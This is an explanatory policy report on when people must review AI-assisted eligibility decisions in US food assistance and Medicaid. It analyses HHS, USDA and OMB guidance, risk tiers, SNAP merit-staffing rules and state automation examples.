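# When a Person Must Review AI-Assisted Decisions on US Public Benefits

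## How benefits are decided and where the federal guidance came from

State agencies in the United States decide who receives food assistance and public health coverage, and they rely on software at almost every step. This software ranges from tools that only copy data between screens to systems that renew or end a family's health coverage without anyone looking at the case. States now also use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. Federal law and guidance determine which decisions a person must still make, check or reconsider.

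The guidance consists mainly of two documents dated 29 April 2024. One is a plan from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2024) for the benefits it funds. The other is the Department of Agriculture's (USDA) *Framework for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers its nutrition programs. The two documents share whole paragraphs but differ in how firmly they word the same advice. Both build on much older program law.

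### The two programs

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, gives low-income households a monthly sum on a payment card that they can spend only on food. About 36 million people receive it, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* in Newsweek. Congress and USDA set the income limits, the benefit formula and the deadlines. States, or counties in some states, take the applications, employ the workers and buy the computer systems. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, but H.R. 1, the 2025 budget law, will make most states with high payment error rates pay a share. USDA oversees the states through its Food and Nutrition Service (FNS), which it renamed the Food and Nutrition Administration on 1 June 2026; the documents from 2024 and 2025 use the older name. The rules that states must program into their systems also keep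 changing. USDA estimates that a change it proposed in November could end eligibility for about 6.3 million people by fiscal year 2029, according to PBS News' *Trump administration plans to make it harder to get grocery assistance* (2026).

Medicaid is public health coverage for people with low incomes: children, pregnant women, people with disabilities, older people who need long-term care and, in most states, other adults. HHS oversees it through the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). Federal and state governments split the cost, and states have more freedom than in SNAP to choose whom and what they cover. For most people under 65, eligibility depends on income as the tax rules count it, which a computer can often check against existing records. Eligibility based on disability or the need for long-term care is harder to automate because the state may need medical evidence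 and details of the person's savings.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a mother with two children applies for both programs on her state's website. Before any official sees her application, software skips questions that do not apply to her and flags answers that may affect eligibility. It can also turn a photograph of a pay stub into text. She may also have asked a chatbot a question before applying. One risk HHS lists for such tools is that they can lead eligible people to believe they are ineligible. That failure is hard to detect because a person who never applies receives no denial and has nothing to appeal.

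SNAP then requires an interview, usually by telephone. Software can schedule the call, transcribe it or suggest questions to the worker. Medicaid does not require a family like hers to appear for an interview, so her Medicaid application can move ahead while her SNAP application waits for an interview slot.

Next the state verifies what she has reported by comparing her identity, wages and immigration status with government and commercial databases. Automation saves the most typing at this step. If the records match the form, she may have to do nothing. If they do not, the state asks for documents and sets a deadline, and she can lose the benefit for missing it even if she qualifies. A refusal for a missed step, with no finding that the person is ineligible, is called a procedural denial. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in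 Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, about one in three people who apply for SNAP receive a procedural denial. Checks continue after enrollment. USDA (2026) describes a procedure for matching state SNAP records against federal databases, partly to find people enrolled twice.

The eligibility determination comes next, and much of it is arithmetic. A household's monthly SNAP benefit is roughly

$$\text{benefit} = \text{maximum for the household's size} - 0.3 \times \text{net income},$$

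where net income is what remains after deductions for costs such as rent and child care. A net income of \$500 therefore takes \$150 off the maximum. No AI is needed for that. The judgment lies in the inputs: who belongs to the household, whether last month's overtime will continue, whether a handwritten letter from an employer is good enough. SNAP law reserves this determination for public employees hired under civil-service rules, while a Medicaid system can in many cases approve coverage with no worker involved. The state has 30 days to decide on SNAP, or seven if the household has almost no money. For Medicaid the limit is 45 days, or 90 where eligibility rests on a disability.

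The mother then receives a notice that states the decision, the reason for it and her right to a fair hearing, which is a formal appeal before an impartial official. Eligibility systems usually assemble these notices from stock paragraphs that match a reason code, and newer tools can draft or translate them. If the code is wrong, the explanation is wrong too, even when the decision is right.

Some months later, the recipient must renew her benefits. For SNAP, she must file a renewal and usually complete another interview at least once a year. For Medicaid, the state must first attempt an ex parte renewal, using data it already holds or can obtain without asking her for anything. It sends her a form only if that fails. Medicaid can therefore go further without human involvement at renewal than at any other stage, which benefits most families but risks repeating one mistake across a whole state.

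### Which software counts as AI

Each state's main eligibility system applies a very long set of rules written by people, so the same facts always give the same answer. When the answer is wrong, somebody has misread the policy, miscoded it or entered bad data, and the error recurs in every similar case until someone fixes it. A bot, or robotic process automation, works on top of such a system and repeats a worker's routine keystrokes without any discretion. For example, it might copy a wage figure from a trusted database into the case file and alert the worker to look at it.

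In machine learning, developers supply past cases, and the program uses them to set its own weights for predicting something about a new case, such as the chance that it contains a payment error. No official wrote the resulting rule, so officials cannot compare it with the regulation line by line. Generative AI produces new text, such as a summary of a case file, a draft letter, or an answer to an applicant. Its answers to the same question can vary, and a fluent answer may be false.

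Both 2024 documents rely on Memorandum M-24-10, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had issued a month earlier to govern federal agencies' own use of AI. The memo's definition of AI, which the USDA framework reproduces, excludes bots and any system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Under the definition, no system is too simple to qualify as AI, and a system counts whether or not a person supervises it. Whether the guidance covers a system therefore depends on where the software's rules came from, regardless of how much the system affects people. The guidance covers a small statistical model that weighs three facts about a case, but not a statewide system that uses hand-written rules to renew or end coverage for a million people.

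That is an awkward place to draw the line, because much of the known harm came from fixed rules. In 2016 Arkansas began using a scoring formula instead of nurses' judgment to set disabled Medicaid enrollees' hours of home care, and many people lost hours. In 2023 CMS found that renewal systems in about 30 states were checking eligibility for the household as a whole, although the rules require a check of each member. Children lost coverage for which they still qualified, and nearly half a million people eventually had their coverage restored.

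HHS and USDA evidently saw the difficulty. Both "strongly encouraged" states to apply the same principles to automation that does not use AI, including by looking for older systems that affect people's rights and checking them for bias. But in the same passages, both departments said they were not changing how they oversee such systems.

### What the 2023 order asked for

The narrowing to AI was the departments' own. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 had spoken of "automated or algorithmic systems", which on an ordinary reading takes in fixed-rule software as well. Section 7.2(b), in the official text on govinfo, gave HHS 180 days to publish a plan and USDA the same 180 days to issue guidance. M-24-10 was to inform both. The assignments overlap without matching:

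| Subject | What the HHS plan was to promote | What the USDA guidance was to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Assessing whether qualified people can get benefits | That programs "maximize program access for eligible recipients" |
| Staff | Keeping appropriate discretion for expert agency staff | Use of automation consistent with merit staffing rules |
| Notification | Telling recipients that such systems are present | Identifying when a state must notify the Secretary of Agriculture |
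| Errors | Regular evaluation to detect unjust denials | Auditing and, if necessary, correcting the logic behind an individual decision |
| Appeal | Processes for appealing denials to human reviewers | Identifying when people can appeal to a human reviewer or get other help from a person |
| Fairness | Analysis of whether outcomes are equitable and just | Analysis of whether outcomes are equitable |

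The HHS column is mostly about benefit recipients, who should be told that a system is in use and protected by checks for wrongful denials. USDA's assignment is more administrative. It includes reporting to Washington and requires that an auditor be able to reconstruct an individual decision. It also refers to staffing law that already bound SNAP agencies, while the HHS assignment has only a looser phrase about discretion.

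Both mandates provide for a person to reconsider a decision after it has gone against someone, but neither requires a person to approve a denial before it takes effect. USDA went beyond its instructions by adding that requirement when it wrote the framework.

### How binding the two documents are

HHS called the recommendations in its plan "not mandatory" and "general in nature". The plan leaves existing federal policy in place, and any duty it mentions to notify HHS of an AI system or get approval for one comes from an earlier requirement. USDA's framework covers all 16 FNS nutrition programs, from school meals to SNAP. It also offers recommendations and does not replace existing law on merit staffing, appeal rights or the advance planning of state computer systems. *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024), from the state agencies' association APHSA, describes the contents of both documents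 as recommendations, supports and example use cases.

Even so, USDA's wording is stronger than HHS's in several places. Under the USDA framework, agencies "should ensure" that staff who oversee an AI system understand how it works and have the authority to override it. The HHS passage is nearly identical, except that agencies "may seek to ensure" these things. If an evaluation finds biased results, USDA says the AI "cannot be used", while HHS says its use "should be discontinued". USDA also uses "must" in several places, including on explaining adverse actions, which are decisions that deny, reduce or end benefits or impose a penalty. A "must" in a document of recommendations probably binds a state only as far as a statute or regulation already does, but it still shows what the state's overseer expects.

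Both departments meant to go further. USDA announced that individual programs would follow up with regulations or guidance containing required practices. HHS gave itself twelve months, until April 2025, to consider clarifying open topics, including the role of human intervention in systems that affect rights, when people can appeal to a human reviewer because a decision was automated, and when they must be able to reach a person for help. HHS had been assigned similar questions in the order, and its plan postponed them.

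### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025), which revoked a long list of earlier orders. The same order instructed two White House policy directors to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), issued three days later, set up a second review, specific to AI, and required agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy of American AI dominance. It also gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10, which OMB replaced with M-25-21 in April 2025.

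Neither order mentions the HHS plan or the USDA framework. Revoking an order ends the instruction to write guidance but does not automatically cancel guidance a department has already published, which is why the reviews were needed. The status of the two documents therefore depends on what the departments did next, and that status is not clear from official pages.

The best official evidence that the HHS plan is still in effect is the department's own announcement, which carried no notice of withdrawal in November 2025. This evidence is weak because the page still described HHS as acting "in alignment with OMB Memorandum M-24-10" seven months after OMB had replaced the memorandum. It looks more like a page nobody has revisited than a statement of current policy. There is less official evidence for the USDA framework. The web version from USDA (2024) establishes the text and date, but not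 the current status. Outside trackers provide slight evidence that the framework is still in effect. In May 2026, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as enacted, although AGORA marks the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI as defunct. The Digital Government Hub, a library of resources for benefits agencies, still listed the framework in August 2026 without any note of withdrawal.

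There is also no clear replacement. HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB M-25-21* (2025) and its December 2025 AI strategy deal mainly with AI inside the department. The law firm Epstein Becker & Green read them as an effort to promote AI deployment there. USDA likewise describes its newer AI strategy as support for its own mission and operations. These documents offer little advice to state officials on running a benefits program. An HHS technical-assistance site for cash-assistance agencies instead directs readers to the Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*, a private research organization's guide to AI systems that carry out tasks with less human involvement.

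It therefore cannot be determined whether either document is formally in force. Losing them may matter little in practice, since neither created much law. The follow-up that was supposed to turn their advice into requirements is more likely to be lost. The agency that would write it for SNAP is being reorganized. USDA (2026) announced in April that program leadership and staff would leave Washington for other locations, and its reorganization page lists court stay orders from September and October.

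SNAP agencies have one later federal document, a revised memo on "advanced automation technologies" that FNS issued to all of them on 24 February 2025, five weeks after the revocation. USDA (2025) encourages states to use such tools within the limits of statute and regulation. The memo covers bots as well as AI, so it applies to software that the 2024 framework leaves out.

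## How the guidance sorts uses of AI by risk

HHS and USDA classify AI by how it is used, not by product. The same language model can suggest plainer wording for a leaflet and recommend a denial of benefits, and the two uses carry different duties. USDA also applies its framework only to the function that relies on AI, not to the rest of the information system. If a state adds a machine-learned fraud score to a rules-based eligibility system, it should classify the score but need not classify the rest of the system.

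A state first identifies the use, then checks whether it is on a list of purposes that OMB presumes to affect rights or safety. If it is not, the state asks whether the AI's output influences a decision about someone. The answers determine the state's duties. For the riskiest uses, these include testing for bias before launch, a new evaluation at least once a year, and possibly federal review. For the least risky, a federal program may ask only for a report that the tool exists.

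### The "principal basis" test

The 2024 memo M-24-10, which OMB titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defines AI as "rights-impacting" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or entity. The decision or action must also have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on that person's civil rights or privacy, equal opportunities, or access to critical government services. The memorandum lists health care, social services and essential goods as examples of critical services, so Medicaid and SNAP qualify. A parallel "safety-impacting" category matters less for benefits, except for uses such as health screening.

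OMB did not define "a principal basis", although the "a" implies that a decision can have more than one. It worded its list of presumed uses more broadly, to cover AI that agencies use to "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes, including eligibility for benefits, the detection of fraud and penalties. A federal agency could take a tool off the list only if its Chief AI Officer concluded, after a documented risk assessment specific to that tool, that it did not meet the definition. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. HHS and USDA passed the list on to the states, but their tiers include no comparable procedure for removing a tool.

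### Why a recommendation counts as a decision

Both departments give the example of a tool that decides eligibility and puts the decision into effect, which they class as rights-impacting, if the law allows such a tool at all. They class a tool that recommends a decision for a caseworker to review and act on the same way. The reasoning follows OMB's M-24-10, which counted the risks of AI whether it "merely informs" a decision or fully automates it, and whether or not a person oversees it.

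A state therefore cannot move an AI system that recommends eligibility decisions to a lower risk tier by having a caseworker review its recommendations. If human review lowered the tier, agencies could keep nearly any system out of the top tier by naming someone who reviews its output.

### Three tiers at HHS, four groupings at USDA

HHS sorts uses of AI into three tiers: those it presumes to affect rights or safety, those that may do so, and those that are unlikely to. USDA has four tiers. The top two are the same as HHS's, the third is for AI with human oversight, and the lowest is for what USDA calls "enabling" uses.

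Both departments base their top risk tier on OMB's list. USDA's examples include determining eligibility and benefit amounts, ending benefits, deciding appeals, analyzing data for fraud and controlling who can log in to a benefits portal. A tool that assigns cases to workers by predicted difficulty is also in this tier if it affects how managers judge those workers. HHS also includes more routine work, such as checking application inputs for accuracy and completeness, issuing notices and providing customer service.

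The "may impact" tier covers tools that inform a decision without "patently" influencing it. Both departments give the same two examples: chatbots or policy summarizers that help staff answer questions, and chatbots that the public uses.

USDA's oversight group includes translations that a skilled human translator validates, plain-language rewrites that a program expert checks, and scanned documents that an expert validates after conversion. HHS puts most of these in its lowest tier, along with first drafts of documents, back-up transcripts of conversations, and summaries of case files. Placing summaries there is questionable, because a summary that omits a recent job loss could lead a caseworker to the wrong answer as surely as a bad recommendation could.

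Under USDA's scheme, a tool's classification can depend on the state's staffing. A machine translation of a denial notice into Spanish is in the oversight group if a human translator validates it, and presumptively rights-impacting if nobody does. A state that lays off its translators can therefore move the tool up two groups even if the software stays the same. HHS makes much the same distinction, since its lowest tier covers only first drafts of translations that a person with language expertise will review and approve.

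The lowest-risk group in both documents contains voice-recognition phone menus, software that transcribes uploaded documents, made-up data for testing computer systems, and search tools that find the relevant page of the policy manual for caseworkers.

### Classifying five tools

| Tool | HHS | USDA | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility recommender | Presumed | Presumed | A caseworker's review does not change it |
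| Policy-search assistant for staff | Unlikely | Enabling | Summarizing the policy moves it to "may impact" |
| Generative chatbot for the public | May impact, or presumed | May impact | Preset answers written by people move it to the lowest tier |
| Document scanner | Unlikely | Enabling, or human oversight | Checking the application for completeness makes it presumed at HHS |
| Fraud score | Presumed | Presumed | A human investigator does not change it |

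The recommender and the fraud score are easy to classify by risk because their purpose is on the guidance's list. The policy-search assistant is nearly as easy to classify when it only points to the official text, since the caseworker still reads the rule. It is harder to classify when it generates its own answers, because the caseworker may never see the rule.

The scanner is riskier than its tier suggests. A misread digit that overstates a household's income lowers its SNAP benefit. If no one checks the figure before it enters the calculation, the scanner's output appears to be a principal basis for the benefit amount. USDA places transcription of uploaded documents in its lowest group and conversion of scans with expert validation in the group above, but a state could reasonably describe the same product either way. The sensible reading is that a scanner is low-risk only if someone compares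 the figure with the document before it is used to calculate the benefit.

Public chatbots are the hardest use to classify. HHS lists public-facing chatbots as uses that may affect rights, but it also presumes an effect on rights when AI provides customer service or answers "certain questions regarding program requirements and applicability", without specifying which questions. Those questions presumably include whether a mother earns too much for SNAP but not when an office is open, and a generative chatbot can answer both in one conversation.

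### Whether states can apply the "may impact" tier consistently

HHS puts staff chatbots in two tiers. A chatbot that answers workers' questions in real time may affect rights, while one that directs workers to a passage in the manual is unlikely to, provided that workers must check the passage before proceeding. Two states could therefore classify the same product differently if only one requires that check. This is defensible because the requirement changes the risk, but the lower classification then depends on workers following the rule even while a caller waits.

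The criterion for classifying a staff chatbot as rights-impacting is weaker. Both departments warn that staff tools may be rights-impacting if they lead to "increased rates of incorrect information" or to adverse outcomes, but neither gives a baseline or a threshold. To apply the criterion, a state would have to know how often its workers gave wrong answers before using the chatbot and decide how large an increase matters.

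Timing is also a problem because USDA wants states to evaluate rights-impacting AI for bias before they use it, but a state can observe a higher error rate only once people are using the tool. If a state finds after six months that a chatbot is rights-impacting, it has already missed the evaluation before use. USDA reduces the problem by asking states to report "may impact" tools to FNS and assess them. But states are still unlikely to classify generative chatbots the same way under this guidance. The cautious approach is to treat a chatbot as rights-impacting until a pilot has measured its errors.

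### What the 2025 memorandum changed

OMB's 2025 memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, differs in tone from M-24-10 but keeps much of its structure. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to a decade of advocacy in civil society, industry and academia.

M-25-21 merges rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact" AI, and keeps the principal-basis test. Eligibility for benefits, fraud detection, penalties and some translation remain on the presumed list. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

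- testing before deployment
- a written impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews
- ongoing monitoring
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight
- a route to human review and appeal
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

An agency that had not put these practices in place by 3 April 2026 had to stop using the tool. Small, short pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, and the officer can waive individual practices for a particular system, as under the earlier memo.

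| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| When the presumption applies | The AI controls or significantly influences a listed activity | The AI serves as a principal basis for a decision in a listed category |
| Who can rebut it | The Chief AI Officer, after a risk assessment and with a report to OMB | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
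| Human oversight | The agency identifies decisions the AI may not make without additional oversight | The agency ensures oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| After an adverse decision | Notice that AI was involved, plus human reconsideration where practicable | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Opting out | A human alternative where practicable, except for AI used only against fraud or crime | Only in pilots, when possible |
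| Bias | Testing for disparities between demographic groups, and mitigation | Monitoring for violations of civil rights law, and plans to mitigate expected harm |

The change to the presumption could matter most. Under M-24-10, a tool that significantly influenced eligibility decisions was on the list, and the agency had to justify taking it off. Under M-25-21, the presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so the agency must answer most of the question before the presumption applies. OMB added a footnote saying that AI can be used in a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. Human oversight still does not exempt a tool, but an agency can now argue more easily that the caseworker's own assessment was the real basis for the decision and the AI's output was only background.

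Under both memos, agencies must provide human oversight and some way to reach a person after a decision, which can be an existing appeals process. Neither memo requires a person to approve a denial before it takes effect.

### What reaches the states

Neither M-25-21 nor M-24-10 imposes any duty on a state agency running SNAP or Medicaid. M-25-21 "governs only agencies' own use of AI", and OMB uses "agencies" to mean federal ones. The statutory definition it adopts expressly excludes the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories, and does not list states. M-24-10 had the same limit. In a footnote to M-24-10, OMB told federal agencies that they did not have to make the minimum practices a criterion for awarding federal money, though it encouraged them to consider doing so. M-25-21 has no such footnote.

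The memos affect states only through advice from HHS and USDA. USDA copied the definition of rights-impacting AI into its framework, so states can still read the definition there. HHS "strongly encourages" states to follow the minimum practices in section 5(c) of M-24-10, a memo OMB has since rescinded. A state that still follows that advice would tell people when AI contributed to a denial and let them opt out of AI where practicable. OMB no longer lists either practice as a general minimum for federal agencies, so the advice to states is now stricter than the federal government's own rule.

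M-25-21 can still affect applicants directly when a federal agency runs the AI. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* describes a CMS identity-checking tool in a support system for eligibility workers. CMS labels the tool high-impact and reports that it will "make the adjudication decision", but does not make clear which decision that is.

### How HHS and USDA classify their own systems

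HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) commits the department's divisions, including CMS, to the minimum practices. HHS's acting Chief AI Officer decides whether to waive requirements for a high-impact use, or to pause or halt the use. When HHS published the plan in September 2025, it was still developing "clear metrics" for judging which uses are high-impact.

HHS has since labeled only two of its AI uses high-impact, according to FedScoop, compared with 59% of uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs and 36% at the Justice Department. HHS presumed another 13 to be high-impact, then decided they were not. None of the four uses it put in the rights- or safety-impacting categories in 2024 carries the new label. Government Executive (2026) reported 447 active uses of all kinds at HHS, up from 271 a year earlier, and 445 high-impact uses across the federal government.

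The low count does not prove that HHS misclassified anything, because states make most Medicaid decisions and their tools would not appear in a federal inventory. But some entries are harder to explain. HHS intends to have generative AI read essays for health-service scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring", yet it does not list that use as even presumptively high-impact. Under the plan, a state tool that scored benefit applications for a worker to review would have been in the top tier in 2024. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that HHS appears to be using "principal basis" as a workaround. HHS did not answer the outlet's questions.

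USDA may not have sorted its uses of AI by risk at all. *USDA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Alvares, 2025) states that the Chief AI Officer reviews every use in the department's inventory and settles its classification with the business owner. The plan does not mention SNAP or FNS. The department's inspector general requested the paperwork for eight uses whose descriptions suggested high impact, and found that officials had not performed or documented the required reviews (USDA OIG, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, 2026). The inspector general also reported that the department missed the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices. Eight hand-picked cases cannot show how common the failure is among USDA's 82 operational uses, but officials also told the inspectors that they had not updated or written any AI policies.

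The gap matters for benefits because USDA's AI strategy (USDA, 2025) lists detecting fraud and improper payments as an intended use, and OMB's presumed list includes fraud detection in government services. USDA agreed to require an impact assessment for every AI use, with an estimated completion date of 30 September 2026. That requirement would cover USDA's own tools, but a fraud score that a state runs on its SNAP caseload would still fall under the 2024 framework and SNAP law.

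## What SNAP law reserves for public employees

SNAP law limits automation mainly through an older staffing rule. The Food and Nutrition Act requires states to use merit system personnel, meaning civil-service employees, to certify households for benefits. The rule does not mention software, but FNS applies it to bots and AI, so it is probably the firmest legal limit on what a SNAP agency can automate.

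### Which tasks belong to merit staff

The requirement is in section 11(e)(6) of the Act and in the regulation at 7 CFR 272.4(a). A toolkit for states, USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), reserves these functions for merit staff:

- interviewing applicants
- determining eligibility
- accepting and processing appeals about eligibility or benefits
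- handling complaints about a specific case
- acting on changes or other information that could affect eligibility or the benefit amount

If the state notifies FNS, contractors and other non-merit staff can scan documents, run data matches and tell callers why the agency denied their cases. If FNS also approves, they can answer policy questions, schedule interviews and help people fill in applications.

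In practice, the division of work between contractors and merit employees often depends on which fields of the eligibility system each can edit. A contractor who takes a call about a new job can type the details into a comment field, but a merit employee must decide whether the job changes the benefit. A contractor can also tell a household that two of its four pay stubs have arrived, but cannot decide that two are enough.

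The Act does not explain the rule, but the personnel standards it refers to suggest a reason. Those standards, which are based on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, require agencies to hire on ability and protect employees from partisan pressure. The rule may therefore be meant to ensure that officials who decide which families get food assistance do not owe their jobs to a politician or fear losing them over an unpopular approval.

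FNS gives a more practical reason in the toolkit. When states used contractors for parts of certification, cases passed between many people, and many contractor staff knew too little about the program. FNS blames these arrangements for "systemic failures" that cost the federal government a lot of money and harmed many applicants.

### Indiana's privatized system, 2006 to 2009

Indiana ran the best-known test of contracting out benefits work. In December 2006 it signed a ten-year, roughly \$1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernize how the state handled SNAP, Medicaid and cash assistance. About 1,500 state employees moved to a subcontractor. Applicants would use a website and call centers instead of a caseworker in the county office, and send their documents to a central processing site. State employees kept the final decision on eligibility.

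The new system divided each case into tasks and gave each task to the next available worker, so nobody was responsible for a family's whole case. Documents went missing, and when a form did not reach the file or an applicant missed a scheduled call, the state could issue a procedural denial for "failure to cooperate".

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks reports that Indiana denied more than a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the three years before. Some of that rise came from the recession, which led more people to apply. Stronger evidence comes from the state's combined SNAP error rate, which she reports rose from 5.9% in 2006 to 19.4% in 2008, mostly because of wrongful denials.

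The rollout had reached 59 of the state's 92 counties when Governor Mitch Daniels, who had championed the project, canceled the contract in October 2009. The state replaced the project with a hybrid system that restored local offices and face-to-face help. Indiana and IBM then sued each other. The Indiana Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that IBM had materially breached the contract, and IBM ended up owing the state about \$78 million.

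Indiana outsourced and automated at the same time, so the harm done by contractors cannot be separated from the harm done by software. Its experience does show that reserving the final decision for a public employee offers little protection if other people control the case file. A state worker who opened a case marked as missing documents had little basis for approving it, even if the applicant had sent everything.

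FNS soon tightened its rules, shifting its focus from the final decision to the steps before it. In November 2009, a USDA letter warned states that outsourcing intake had made enrollment more cumbersome. Two months later, FNS's *Federal Support for Enrollment and Application Processing Costs* (2010) identified the parts of program administration for which states needed FNS approval to receive federal funding.

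### How the automation memo sorts tools

FNS extended this approach to software in a memo to all state agencies, USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2024), which it revised in February 2025. A state that wants to use a new tool can treat the memo as a series of questions:

1. **Is the tool a bot, or one of the uses listed in the memo?** A bot that performs functions already open to the state's eligibility system or to non-merit staff needs only notice to FNS of a "major change" under 7 CFR 272.15.
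2. **Is it AI, or any other advanced automation that the memo does not list?** The state must ask FNS to review and approve it before using it.
3. **Would an unlisted tool apply a policy that departs from the rules?** A departure from the regulations needs a waiver under 7 CFR 272.3. A departure from the Act itself needs a demonstration project under section 17(b).

The state must notify FNS at least 120 days before the change. It need not wait for FNS to acknowledge the notice, but FNS can order it to reverse a change that breaks the rules and can withhold federal money. States must also report data on major changes every quarter, from the quarter before a pilot until a year after full implementation, according to PRIA's *USDA Refines SNAP Change Reporting for States*, which summarizes a USDA notice. USDA also plans to collect extra data on bots and non-merit staff.

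The second question covers more than machine learning. FNS includes any tool that uses "logic" to flag case records for more review than standard processing requires, so even a hand-written rule that selects cases for extra review may need approval. The error-flagging tools that Blake reports in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia appear to fit this description.

A request for approval must contain:

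- an account of how the tool's design and use reduce potential bias
- its expected effect on access to the program, the duties of merit staff, system security, equitable administration and privacy
- a summary of how the state will audit individual actions by the tool when someone appeals
- the procedures for monitoring the tool's accuracy and equity over time

The audit requirement is hard to meet with a machine-learning system because the state must be able to reconstruct what the tool did in an individual household's case, not just report its average accuracy.

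The memo is less clear about how states get approval. Its introduction gives them two routes, notice or a waiver, but a later passage calls for "review and approval" of AI, with waivers also needed for tools that depart from the rules. APHSA, the state agencies' association, read the memo to mean that any use of AI needs a waiver or a demonstration project. The later passage supports a less burdensome reading, in which AI that stays within existing rules needs approval but no waiver. The difference matters because a demonstration project must be cost neutral, include a robust evaluation and, by APHSA's account, last no more than five years and affect no more than 15% of the population.

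### What the 2025 revision changed

The revision changed FNS's stated reasons but not the procedure. In 2024 FNS said it had considered Executive Order 14110 when deciding which tools need approval, and it listed equity among the order's requirements. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) omits the order and drops equity from the list of factors, which still includes civil rights, privacy, risk management and support for American workers.

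FNS did not apply the edit throughout. States must still explain a tool's effect on "equitable program administration" and how they will monitor its equity. The state examples are also unchanged. A state that prepared a request under the first version could therefore submit it under the second after changing little more than the date.

### What FNS lets bots do alone

The memo lists 13 uses in eight states that FNS has acknowledged as major changes. Many are chatbots and phone agents that answer questions about a case. The most informative ones go further and process part of the case:

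| State | What the software does | What is left to a merit worker |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Fills in certain recertifications and flags mismatches with the existing record | Reviewing the case and recertifying the household |
| Illinois, Kentucky, New Mexico | Processes periodic reports that show no change | Reports that are incomplete or show a change |
| New Mexico | Registers applications from people the system already knows | Registering everyone else |
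| Texas | Sends an adverse action notice to one-person households reported deceased | Nothing that the memo mentions |

Georgia's bot handles recertifications only when the applicant has supplied documents electronically for everything reported. It prepares the whole case but cannot certify it. The periodic report in the second row is a form that some households file between certifications to say whether their circumstances have changed. If nothing has changed, the benefit continues. Kentucky's version collects the answers and a spoken signature by telephone.

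Whether a tool needs approval does not depend on whether it is called AI. Kentucky uses optical character recognition to scan documents, and Arizona uses speech recognition to transcribe callers' answers. Such tools commonly rely on machine learning, but these two require only notice, not approval, because FNS has already accepted those uses.

Bots can also do at least one thing that contractors can't. New Mexico's bot can register an application in the eligibility system, which the toolkit forbids non-merit staff to do. According to APHSA, FNS interprets bots as non-merit staff, but the FNS memo also compares them with the states' own eligibility systems, many of which have "more sophisticated functionality". A bot can therefore take over a task that the main system could perform, even if a contractor isn't allowed to do it.

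### Whether the Texas bot fits

These examples suggest that the merit rule reserves work that requires judgment for merit workers and lets software do the rest. FNS defines a bot by its "non-discretionary logic", and it describes Georgia's phone agents as leaving any update that requires judgment to merit workers.

The Texas bot passes that test, at least as designed. It collects death records from the state's vital statistics bureau and the Social Security Administration and looks for a perfect match in the eligibility system. If the match is correct, a worker has no judgment left to make, because a one-person household has no surviving member whose benefit would need to be recalculated.

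Georgia's bot has to stop before completing a renewal because certification belongs to merit staff, not because renewals always require discretion. When every document is in and every figure matches the record, renewing a household takes about as little judgment as closing the case of someone who has died, but FNS still requires a worker to complete the renewal.

If certification is the dividing line, the no-change reports fit because they leave an existing certification in place, but the Texas bot does not. FNS's toolkit counts changes that may affect a participant's eligibility among the certification functions and reserves action on such information for merit staff. Updating a case so that it sends an adverse notice is hard to describe as anything other than acting on such information.

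Errors in death records weaken the remaining defense, that death is a simple fact. Even a perfect match shows only that the record refers to the recipient, not that the recipient has died. The Social Security Administration said in March 2025 that less than one-third of 1% of the roughly 3 million death reports it receives each year are wrong. That could still be close to 10,000 living people a year, though only some of them would receive SNAP and live alone. A notice gives such a person a chance to object, but someone who is ill or has moved may not see it in time.

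The Texas bot is therefore best understood as an exception that FNS tolerated, and it is a weak precedent for automating other adverse actions. A worker could check each match with a phone call, which is little effort compared with the harm of cutting off a living person's food assistance. USDA's later rule that a person must approve adverse decisions would not settle whether a person must review the bot's decisions, because the rule applies to AI and the Texas tool is a bot.

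### Accountability against backlogs

FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, argues for strict merit staffing. It says that merit workers receive extensive training, must meet performance standards, and have professional obligations that promote impartial decisions, while private contractors have a profit motive and often know the program less well. FRAC attributes states' staffing problems to underfunding and attrition, which it says contractors would not fix.

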